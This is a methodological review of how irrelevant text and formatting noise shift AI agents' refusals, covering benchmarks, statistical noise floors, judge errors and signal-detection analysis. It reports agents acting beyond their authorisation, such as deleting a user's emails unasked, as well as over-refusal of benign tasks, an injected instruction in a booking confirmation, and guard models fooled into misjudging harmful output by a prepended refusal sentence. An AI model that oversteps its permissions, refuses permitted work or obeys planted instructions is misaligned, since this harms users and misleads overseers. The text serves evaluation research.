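# How irrelevant content and formatting noise change the refusals of AI agents

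## Refusals, AI agents and irrelevant content

An AI agent is a large language model that uses software tools in a loop to search, read files, send messages and run code until a task is complete. Developers train most such models to decline certain requests, such as help with fraud or with threatening someone. Whether an agent declines should depend on what the user wants done and whether the agent may do it, not on an unrelated brochure in the same folder or whether the request is written as a sentence or a bulleted list. There is evidence that such irrelevant details sometimes affect refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) found that long stretches of random text changed the refusal rates of some agents by tens of percentage points, raising them in one model and lowering them in another.

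### What an agent reads

The word "agent" has had many meanings, but usage has lately converged. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same wording. In each turn of the loop, the model receives a text and produces a continuation. If the continuation is a tool call (the name of a function and its arguments, such as a search query), the surrounding program runs the function, appends the output to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message to the user.

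A model's context is the text it receives at each turn. It usually starts with a system prompt, which sets out the developer's rules and the agent's role, and descriptions of the available tools. The user's request comes next, followed by the documents the agent opens, the outputs of its tools and its own earlier messages. In a long session, the context also includes the remains of earlier tasks. Anthropic points out that an agent running in a loop keeps adding to this text. Much of the added text was not chosen for its relevance to the request.

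Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, a set of safety tests for agents, put this in symbols. Before step t the agent has the history

hₜ = (x, o₀, u₁, a₁, o₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the user's instruction, each o is something the agent observed, each u is a piece of its reasoning and each a is an action. The next thought and action are a random draw from a distribution that depends on the whole of hₜ. To refuse is one possible draw. Special markers do separate the user's words from a tool's output, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and a model has to learn from training which parts of it matter to a refusal. Nothing in the set-up guarantees that it learns this perfectly.

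### What counts as a refusal

A refusal occurs when the agent declines to carry out a request, at once or partway through. A chatbot's refusal is fairly simple to identify because there is one reply to read. An agent may search for a person's address, open two web pages and only then decline to write a threatening letter. Hadeliya and colleagues call this a delayed refusal, meaning one that comes after at least one tool call, the step in which an agent acts. They regard it as the more worrying kind because the early steps may already have done some of the harm. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should ask before acting, also cites work by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a refusal in text did not guarantee a refusal in the tool calls.

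The opposite error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Chat benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with prompts that resemble harmful ones and are not. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) ties the definition to the task and leaves the content aside: a model that declines to translate an offensive letter over-refuses, however offensive the letter, if the translation itself is benign. For agents there is a further complication, since an agent can fail at harmless work merely because it is bad at it. Yang and colleagues therefore count an over-refusal only if the task remained unfinished, a safe next step towards finishing it was available, and the agent refused, stopped or avoided that step. Ordinary incompetence does not count. Nor does a refusal that the rules required, for which *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, gives its judge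 the separate label of justified refusal. (A judge, in this literature, is a model or a fixed rule that labels what the agent did.)

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so the usual safeguard is to pair a harmful task with a harmless one that matches it in tools, length and wording. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs a request to build a website for the anonymous sale of illegal drugs with a request to build the same website for handmade crafts. The two prompts differ in a couple of words and call for the same four tools. Other pairs match less closely. For example, a request to order a forged passport on the dark web is paired with a request to report a lost passport to a consulate. Such pairs are weaker controls, because a difference in refusals might come from the tools or the setting as well as from the harm.

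### Harm and authority

An agent can wrongly exceed its authorisation without causing harm. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. Before returning its list, the agent archives several threads and deletes some promotions without her authorisation, though she loses nothing of value. An action can also be unsafe when the user has authorised it. *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns safety checks for agents on mobile phones, classes sending a message of sexual harassment as unsafe even if the user has fully authorised it, including the text and the recipient.

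People use "refusal" for two different decisions. An agent may decline a harmful request from the user, or it may decline an instruction or a step that conflicts with what the user, or whoever deployed the agent, has allowed. Most published measurements concern harm. Zhang and colleagues criticize agent safety benchmarks in general for this focus, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes suites of harmful requests and of crafted attacks for overlooking cases where agents overstep on innocent tasks.

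Zhang and colleagues found that agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. On matched tasks, the rate was about the same whether the overstep had directly harmful consequences (17.9%) or not (20.8%). If agents respected limits on their authority only as a way of avoiding harm, the gap would probably be larger. It therefore seems unwise to assume that an agent will keep to its permissions after reading a long irrelevant document just because it still refuses harmful requests after reading one.

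Yang and colleagues tried to vary how risky a task looks separately from whether it is permitted, using versions of the same task. GPT-5.5 blocked the forbidden action in 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted ones. A version of Qwen3.8-27B labelled "uncensored" completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and was safe on 66.4% of the routine-looking forbidden ones. These models appear to differ mainly in general caution. But the 28.7% is a completion rate, so the remaining 71.3% were not necessarily all refusals. The forbidden tasks were also made from overtly harmful ones by disguising the intent, so they are weaker evidence about plain overstepping of the email kind.

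### Four kinds of added content

In this literature, "noise" and "distractor" refer to several things that call for different behaviour. The context in the earlier example might contain other text before the request for a drug-selling website.

The text may be irrelevant, such as the opening hours of a museum, a chapter of a novel or random characters. It gives the agent no reason to refuse or comply, so the agent's decision should not change. In the strict sense, a distractor is such content, and padding is a large amount of distractor text placed before or after the task.

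The text may instead be on-topic but harmless, such as an encyclopaedia article on drug prohibition. Refusing is still the right decision when the request is this explicit. Many requests are less explicit, and for those the surrounding subject matter is legitimate evidence of what the user means. On-topic text also introduces alarming words. Hadeliya and colleagues, who used articles related to each category of harm as one type of padding, noted that such material might itself increase refusals. A change in refusals after on-topic text is therefore worth knowing about but not clearly an error.

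When content is relevant to whether an agent should refuse, a change in its refusals may be desirable rather than a failure of robustness. For example, an employer's policy against contacting a certain client is a reason to decline to send that client an otherwise routine email. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured another desirable change. When they added an instruction to the system prompt to refuse malicious or illegal activity, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 48.9% to 82.6%.

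Planted instructions are a separate problem because they test whose instructions the agent follows. *MobileGrail* gives the example of a booking confirmation. An agent that copies an event's address from it into a calendar entry the user requested is doing its job. But if the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, following it would disclose information without the user's authorisation.

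How relevant stray material is to the task strongly affects whether an agent wrongly acts on it. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work in a computer terminal with such material, which it calls distractors, in a wider sense than the one above. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, resisted 88% of the items unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those written to fit the task closely. A single average would hide these differences. Inputs that an adversary has searched out to defeat a model's refusals differ even more from ordinary noise, because the adversary selects them for their effect.

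Formatting noise is a change to layout, punctuation, capitalization, spacing or data format that doesn't affect the meaning. An edit meant as formatting noise can easily change the meaning by accident. For example, removing the quotation marks around a passage can turn something the user was reporting into something the user is asking for. If the meaning does stay the same, the agent's decision to refuse or comply should also stay the same, as with irrelevant text. For other kinds of added content, someone has to decide case by case what the agent should have done.

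### Invariance tests

The idea of testing whether output stays the same when it should came into language processing from software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a method with three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test changes the input so that the answer should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Their main example was sentiment analysis, in which a program labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. For the invariance tests, they added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines, or swapped two neighbouring letters. Across the five systems they tested, the added addresses and names changed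 the output in 7.4% to 24.8% of cases, and the swapped letters changed it in 3.8% to 10.4%.

Applied to refusals, with d(x) for the agent's decision on input x and g for a perturbation (one controlled change to the input), the test is whether

d(g(x)) = d(x).

An invariance test only compares two outputs, so it can be run without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, it can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. An agent that complies with every harmful request passes every invariance test, and so does one that refuses every harmless request. The other two types of test are needed to check that the agent refuses the plain harmful request and stops refusing when that request is changed into its benign twin. Yang and colleagues ask for much the same combination when they write that an agent should stay stable when only the apparent risk changes, and should change its behaviour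 when the evidence changes what is permitted.

### AgentHarm

Several later experiments build on AgentHarm, a benchmark from Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and academic collaborators. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks by hand, ten in each of eleven categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended wording, and each wording comes with or without a hint about which tool to call first, which makes 440 tasks. The paper assigns 44 of these to validation, 264 to a public test set and 132 to a private one. But Hadeliya and colleagues, who extended the benchmark with padding, describe a public test set of 176 tasks, made up of four versions each of 44 base tasks in eight categories. For statistical purposes, 44 is the more relevant number,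 because the four versions of a base task are not independent observations.

Each task needs two to eight different tools from a set of 104, all of them simulated. For example, the dark-web search function returns two invented addresses if the query contains the word "passport" and otherwise reports that it found nothing. Simulation makes the tasks less realistic, but it suits experiments on noise well because the experimenter controls what the tools return and can add a distractor while keeping the rest of the environment fixed.

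Scoring consists of a harm score and a refusal judgment. The harm score measures how much of the malicious task the agent completed, using a rubric written for that task. In the forged-passport case, the rubric checks that the agent called all the required tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, while a language model judges only whether the email really asks for the passport. Partial completion can earn partial credit. A separate refusal judge (GPT-4o with a fixed prompt) reads all the agent's messages, so it also detects refusals that come after several tool calls. It does not count complaints about technical problems or missing information as refusals. The refusal rate combines immediate and delayed refusals, and separating them requires the record of tool calls.

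The harm score cannot substitute for the refusal rate. In the original results, Gemini 1.0 Pro had a harm score of 7.4%. It refused 75.5% of tasks and scored 29.3% on those it did not refuse. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 90.1% on the rest. Both models are long out of date, but any model's harm score can fall because the agent refuses more or because it has become worse at using its tools. A very long context could plausibly cause either. The benign versions of the tasks help distinguish the two because they measure how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

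AgentHarm's benign tasks also measure over-refusal, though not very sensitively. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote them to keep refusals low, and reported that models almost never refused them. A Princeton group ran the benchmark independently and published the results on its leaderboard page, *AgentHarm Benchmark*. It found that GPT-4o refused 0% of the benign tasks and 47.2% of the harmful ones, compared with 7.4% and 88.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13.1% and 80.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

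Two features of the design limit the conclusions it can support. The tasks are explicitly malicious, in English, and without follow-up from the user, so they include few ambiguous cases, where the agent's decision would probably be easiest to change. The standard system prompt also tells the agent to fulfil the request without asking questions, so the agent can't ask for clarification, which would be a reasonable alternative to refusing or complying.

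### One request in three forms

In the drug-marketplace task and its twin, for example, the user asks the agent to find a hosting platform and then write the website. The test of irrelevant content adds a museum visitor's guide before the request, while the test of form presents the request as a numbered list without changing its words.

| What the model reads | Illegal drugs | Handmade crafts |
|---|---|---|
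| The request alone | refuse | carry out |
| The museum guide, then the request | refuse | carry out |
| The request as a numbered list | refuse | carry out |

The agent might refuse the drugs request when it stands alone but carry it out after the museum guide. This is a flip, a change of decision on the same item, in the dangerous direction. The agent might instead refuse both the drugs request and the crafts request after the guide. It would then look perfectly robust if tested only on harmful tasks, and only a comparison with the harmless twin would show that it has become more reluctant in general. Or, given the numbered list, the agent might work through the first item, search for hosting platforms, and decline at the second. A judge that checks only for refusals would record no change, although the refusal is now delayed.

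These outcomes are weak evidence if the agent ran only once in each condition, because the same agent can decide differently on two runs with identical input.

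## How to read a change in refusal rate

### Identical inputs, different decisions

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program running the model picks one token and repeats the step, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it draws tokens at random, and less probable tokens come up more often. The draws depend on a starting number called the seed, so two runs of the same request with different seeds can diverge within a few words and end with a refusal in one run and an answer in the other.

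In *The Instability of Safety* (first posted December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen measured how often a model's refusal of a prompt changes when only the temperature and random seed vary. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose responses received more than one label.

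| Model | All 20 runs | 5 runs at temperature 0 | 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces run-to-run variation but does not remove it, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes the remaining flips in refusal verdicts to the hardware. A server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the rest of the reply then diverges. In that paper's greedy runs, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped.

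To describe a single prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of runs that received the most common label:

SSI(p) = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N,

where N is the number of runs, here 20. A prompt with 16 refusals in 20 runs scores 0.8, and Larsen calls anything lower unstable. By that standard 6.7% of prompts were unstable for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. The index is easier to interpret than the flip rate, which depends heavily on how many runs the experimenter makes. A prompt that a model refuses 98% of the time will still show at least one non-refusal in about a third of 20-run batches.

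These figures probably overstate the problem for plainly dangerous requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that copyright requests were by far the least stable, with 89.3% of the 112 unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. It is debatable whether reproducing a passage from a book is harmful, so much of the measured instability comes from requests that are not clearly harmful. Using three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance) also adds flips. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance. The models were also small and answered in a single reply without tools, so the study gives no direct estimate for large models or for agents.

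Agents have more opportunities to diverge between identical runs, because an early difference in a search query changes what they read afterwards. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which measures task success rather than refusal, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks. In 30.6% of the model–task pairs, the agent succeeded at least once and failed at least once. *BLINDSPOT* measured safety and counted a scenario as failed if any of several identical runs ended in an unsafe completion. It found more failures in every model as it added runs. Such a count can never go down with more runs, but the increase shows that some scenarios had mixed outcomes. *BARC-Bench* (2026) credits an agent with a task only if all five attempts were free of safety violations. An agent that is safe in 95% of independent attempts at every task would score only about 77% on that measure.

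Averages over a whole benchmark are much steadier. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of models that monitor agents and decide when to interrupt them, ran seven models eight times over 1,139 agent records. The standard deviation between runs was under one percentage point for most metrics and 1.22 points at most.

Steady averages and unstable items are compatible. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of one task. Applied to refusals, with pᵢ for the probability that an agent refuses task i, the variance of one yes-or-no outcome on a randomly chosen task is

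Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The left-hand term reflects that the agent nearly always refuses some tasks and rarely refuses others. The right-hand term is the variation that remains when the agent repeats the same task. This variation can be large. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that in an earlier agent benchmark, about half the variance in scores came from repeated runs of the same tasks. But in an average over n tasks, the right-hand term is divided by n, because flips towards refusal and flips away from it mostly cancel. The average can therefore stay the same even when individual decisions change.

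### The change to expect by chance

Suppose an agent refuses a certain request with probability 0.9, and someone runs it once as it stands and once after a museum guide. If the guide has no effect at all, the two decisions still differ with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The guide appears to have removed a refusal in half of those cases and caused one in the other half. An experimenter with 100 such requests should expect about 18 flips even if the perturbation has no effect.

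With ten runs in each condition, chance alone still produces an expected absolute difference of 0.10 between the two refusal rates. (The normal approximation gives 0.107, which is slightly too high for so few runs.) This difference shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

How often a refusal flips by chance depends strongly on the request. Two single runs disagree about 2% of the time on a request that the agent refuses 99% of the time, and half the time on one that it refuses half the time. A suite full of borderline requests will therefore show many flips whether or not the prompts are perturbed. Flip counts are also hard to compare across models, because a model with more borderline requests will look more fragile even if added text affects it no more than the others.

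### The bootstrap noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of apparent change that repeated runs show when nothing in the input has changed. The simplest way to find it is to run the unperturbed condition twice and compare. A more economical way reuses the baseline runs, by a statistical method called the bootstrap. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, use it to study how irrelevant text affects answers to exam questions. They measured accuracy, but the procedure carries over to refusals without alteration:

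1. Run every item repeatedly without the perturbation. They used 20 runs at temperature 1.
2. From these runs alone, draw a mock baseline group and mock perturbed groups of the same sizes as the real ones. The draws are with replacement, so one run can come up several times. In their design the real perturbed runs were two for each of ten irrelevant texts, so they drew ten mock groups of two.
3. Compute the metric on the mock groups exactly as on the real data.
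4. Repeat the draw many times (they used 1,000) and average. The average is the noise floor.
5. Subtract the floor from the value observed in the real experiment.

All the mock groups come from the same unperturbed runs, so any difference between them is due to chance. The correction matters for metrics that ignore the direction of a change or select the worst cases, because chance can only raise these metrics. An average of signed changes doesn't need the correction, because random increases and decreases cancel out.

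If an agent refused one harmful request in 18 of 20 plain runs and 15 of 20 padded runs, the observed gap is 15 percentage points. Mock pairs drawn from the plain runs differ by 7.3 points on average, and subtracting this from the observed gap leaves 7.7 points. About 18% of the mock pairs differ by 15 points or more, so this one request is weak evidence that the padding had an effect. The same gap averaged over a hundred requests would be stronger evidence.

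The floors in the original study were substantial. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the average absolute change in accuracy per question (INS, for instability) was 4.6 points, with a floor of 2.2. Accuracy on the 10% of questions with the largest drops fell by an average of 20.6 points (WTD, for worst-tail degradation), of which luck accounted for 10.6. For gpt-oss-120b on a set of graduate science questions, the floor was 5.3 of the observed 6.6 points.

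Subtraction is only a rough correction, and the paper does not present the result as an unbiased estimate. Where the true effect on an item is large, noise is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so subtracting the whole floor removes too much. With few baseline runs, subtraction removes too little. With only one, every mock group is a copy of that run, so the floor is zero however erratic the agent is. The bootstrap also misses differences between computing jobs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes this about its own bootstrap and also reports the spread over repeated jobs. Running the plain and perturbed conditions together in one job is safer.

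In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues also check the worst cases without using subtraction. They split the runs of each question into two halves, use one half to choose the most degraded questions, and measure the degradation on the other, so chance drops in the first half do not carry over. A list of the ten requests whose refusal rates fell furthest after padding needs the same precaution, because some requests are on the list by chance and their refusal rates will recover when they are run again.

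### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge can change the measured refusal rate even when the responses stay the same. Larsen had two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, label the same 35,005 responses from two of the models. The published counts give a refusal rate of 87.0% with the Llama judge and 80.4% with the Claude judge. This 6.6-point gap is as large as many of the effects that researchers try to detect in experiments on noise.

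The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses. Since most responses were refusals, they would have agreed on 71.2% by chance if each had assigned labels at random at its usual rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (89.1 − 71.2) / (100 − 71.2) = 0.62. Analysts usually describe this as substantial agreement, but two judges who agree this much can still report refusal rates that differ by several points.

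A judge may label identical responses differently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses in 154 cases, and the Claude judge assigned mixed labels in 9 of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Constant error of this kind mostly blurs a comparison. Suppose the agent truly refuses a share r of the tasks, and the judge recognises a true refusal with probability s and mistakes something else for a refusal with probability f. The measured rate is then

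s·r + f·(1 − r).

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true fall of 20 points appears as a fall of 18. It is worse if the error rate changes with the perturbation. Suppose the agent truly refuses half the tasks in both conditions, but padding raises f from 0.05 to 0.20. The measured refusal rate then rises by 7.5 points, even though none of the agent's decisions have changed.

Judges that react to refusal phrasing are quite likely to misclassify responses. The crudest are lists of phrases. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses one alongside a model judge, and the list marks any response containing an expression such as "I cannot", "I apologize" or "illegal" as a refusal. An agent that writes "I cannot open the second file, so I used the first" and finishes a harmful task would count as having refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies a phrase rule to a control set of 15 prompts that models ought to refuse. The rule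 scans only the first 600 characters and treats an empty response as a refusal. This may be harmless on prompts that are clear-cut by design, but on agents it would miss many delayed refusals and count an empty response from a model that broke down under a very long context as a refusal.

Phrases typical of refusals can also mislead model judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether apologies bias safety judges, on the reasoning that models usually apologize when they refuse, so apologetic text is often safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of refusal sentences on nine guard models, which are classifiers that label a response as harmful or not. They added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard 7B's verdict from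 harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of 282 harmful responses. Three control sentences, including one saying that Paris is the capital of France, did so for 0.7%.

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled unharmful, so the guard had no examples of a refusal sentence followed by harmful help. Two guards trained on a more varied set of safe responses changed their verdicts in only 5.6% and 4.9% of cases, close to their rates for the control sentences. This comparison is observational, because the guards differ in other ways too. Five of the nine guards also output a separate refusal label, which the inserted sentences changed from "compliance" to "refusal" in 13.5% to 51.5% of the harmful responses. This finding is the most relevant to refusal rates, because an agent can say it refuses and still use its tools to do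 the task.

Other failures depend on the language or the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that marked a Hindi response as unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original as safe even though it lacked the same warning. The judge detected what a response contained more reliably than what it left out. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested model judges on prompts in African languages and found that up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked. If an evaluator drops such cases, the refusal rate describes only the responses that the judge scored. Checks of a judge against human labels therefore have to cover perturbed responses as well as unperturbed ones.

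### Four causes of one movement

Even when a change in refusal rate exceeds the noise floor and the labels are sound, it can have four causes, which need different remedies.

A refusal rate may change because the agent's refusal threshold has shifted. The agent then distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before but declines more of both, or fewer of both. It may instead have become worse at telling them apart, so it carries out more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones. The rate may also change because the agent has become less capable. If it loses track of its task in a long context, it may produce muddled text or malformed tool calls, which a judge may or may not label as refusals. Lastly, the agent may decline because it lacks information, for example when a retrieval-augmented generation system, which answers from fetched documents, has fetched nothing useful.

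| Cause | Refusals of harmful tasks | Refusals of benign twins | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious threshold | rise | rise | accepted tasks done as well as before |
| Lost discrimination | fall | rise | accepted tasks done as well as before |
| Lost capability | usually fall | usually fall | harmless tasks attempted and botched |
| Missing information | rise | rise | agent names what it lacks, and works once it has it |

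The refusal rate on harmful tasks is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Even when each harmful task has a benign twin, distinguishing missing information from a more cautious threshold requires reading the reasons the agent gives. The entries for lost capability hold only if the judge does not label muddled output as refusal. If it does, refusal rates rise on both harmful and benign tasks.

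### Separating threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a way to separate the threshold from discrimination. Imagine that each request produces in the model some level of apparent harm. Levels for harmless requests scatter in a bell curve around one average, levels for harmful requests scatter equally widely around a higher one, and the model refuses whenever the level exceeds a threshold. Let H be the refusal rate on harmful items and F the refusal rate on their benign twins. Then

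d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and measures discrimination. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the model leans towards complying, and a negative c that it leans towards refusing.

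Suppose padding raises refusals of harmful tasks from 80% to 90% and refusals of their benign twins from 10% to 22%. Then d′ barely changes, going from 2.12 to 2.05, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.25. The agent has become more reluctant in general, which would look like a safety improvement if we measured only the harmful tasks. If refusals of harmful tasks had instead fallen to 70% and refusals of the twins had risen to 20%, c would have moved only to 0.16, but d′ would have dropped to 1.37, meaning the agent had become worse at telling harmful tasks from benign ones.

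The refusal rates that the Princeton group measured on AgentHarm show why it is useful to separate discrimination (d′) from threshold (c). Calculated from those rates, d′ is 2.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.97 for Llama 3.1 405B, while c is nearly the same for both, at 0.13 and 0.14. GPT-4o, which refused none of the benign tasks, discriminated about as well as Claude (d′ is about 2.7, if there were 176 benign tasks), but its threshold was much further towards complying.

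The figure for GPT-4o is approximate because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction replaces the rate h / n, for h refusals among n items, with (h + 0.5) / (n + 1). *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses this correction and the same two formulas to study how well models predict their own refusals. The correction makes the highest possible d′ depend on the number of items, so values near the top of the scale are not comparable between small and large test sets.

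The formulas are also valid only if the other two causes are absent. Suppose an agent with H at 80% and F at 10% garbles a fifth of its outputs at random, and the judge counts those as non-refusals. H falls to 64% and F to 8%, so d′ drops to 1.76 and c rises to 0.52. The agent seems less discriminating and less inclined to refuse, although it decides as before whenever its output is intelligible. Suppose instead that the agent stops for lack of information in a fifth of the runs it would otherwise have carried out, and the judge counts those as refusals. H rises to 84% and F to 28%, so d′ falls to 1.58 and c to −0.21. The analyst should therefore label garbled outputs and requests for missing information separately, and exclude them before computing d′ or c.

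With 44 pairs and one run per condition, the change from 0.22 to −0.25 is only about two standard errors, so chance could also just about explain it.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the method to agents with tools, on tasks where they should abstain and tasks where they should act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The 95% bootstrap confidence interval for the rise in c, over the 526 runs both models shared, was 0.14 to 0.41. The newer model had a stronger bias toward acting but was no better at distinguishing the two kinds of task. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both measures rose, d′ from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. An evaluation that counted only correct abstentions could have missed the gain in discrimination, because a stronger bias toward acting lowers that count.

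### System prompts and the refusal threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether changing the text around a fixed request affects response bias or discriminability. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do when in doubt. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, ten of them on the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

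Averaged over models, the refusal threshold c was 0.553 under the prompts that favour answering and 0.302 under those that favour refusing, and it shifted in that direction for all 13 models. With discrimination (d′) held at 2.35, this shift raises refusals from 73% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. Greater clarity also made models readier to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 across the three levels, but it hardly changed d′, which was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. d′ differed somewhat between prompt families, from 2.25 for the evidence prompts to 2.46 for the answering prompts.

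Gupta and Tanwisuth compare the effects by the share of variance each explains, which was 28.6% for prompt family on c and 8.0% on d′. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for their conclusion. Because c is half a sum and d′ is a whole difference, independent errors in z(H) and z(F) produce only half as much scatter in c, so an equal shift is easier to detect. Doubling c puts the two on the same scale, and the shift between answering and refusing prompts is then 0.50, against 0.21 for the largest reported difference in d′. Their conclusion still holds, but the ratio is closer to two than the variance figures suggest.

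The evidence is stronger for the ten open models than for the three newest ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered only 28 to 30 of the requests. Using the same 28 requests for every model changed the values of d′, but the threshold still moved more than d′ did. Not all of the safe and unsafe requests were matched pairs, so d′ partly reflects differences in subject and style between the two sets.

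The labels are a weaker point. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the response, not the request. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses (a kappa of 0.56). Agreement was good for refusals, at 18 of 21, but poor for responses that declined the harmful part and offered safe help, where the pipeline gave the same label to only 5 of 27. The signal-detection analysis counts such responses as non-refusals, along with requests for clarification, which made up about a third of all responses. A prompt that leads a model to ask a question instead of refusing therefore appears to make its threshold laxer, even if the model gives no harmful help.

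When a system prompt tells a model to refuse unsafe requests, its author wants c to shift. A shift of the same size after irrelevant text such as a museum guide would be an error, because the text gives no instruction. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test irrelevant text, and they leave open whether their findings extend to agents whose context also contains retrieved documents and tool outputs.

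## What irrelevant text does to reasoning and factual answers

Most experiments with irrelevant text use questions with known answers, such as arithmetic problems and exam questions, because wrong answers are easier to identify than wrong refusals. None of the experiments below measured refusals of harmful requests, but they separate the effect of irrelevant content from the effect of length. The most recent one also shows that results on individual items can change greatly while the average stays steady.

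### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many variants of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys $8 bars that each last two months. When the problem also mentioned a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96 instead of $48. Across all problems, the irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 95.0% to 72.4%, measured with step-by-step reasoning.

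They also used a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant of it. Only 6% of the problems passed with step-by-step reasoning, and 18% with the best of the basic prompting methods. This was an early measure of robustness item by item, but it makes the model look more fragile than it is. There were about 40 variants per problem, so a model that solved each variant with an independent probability of 97% would pass only about 30% of problems. Each problem had also already been solved by at least one of the prompting methods, so the baseline looks better than it would on a fresh sample.

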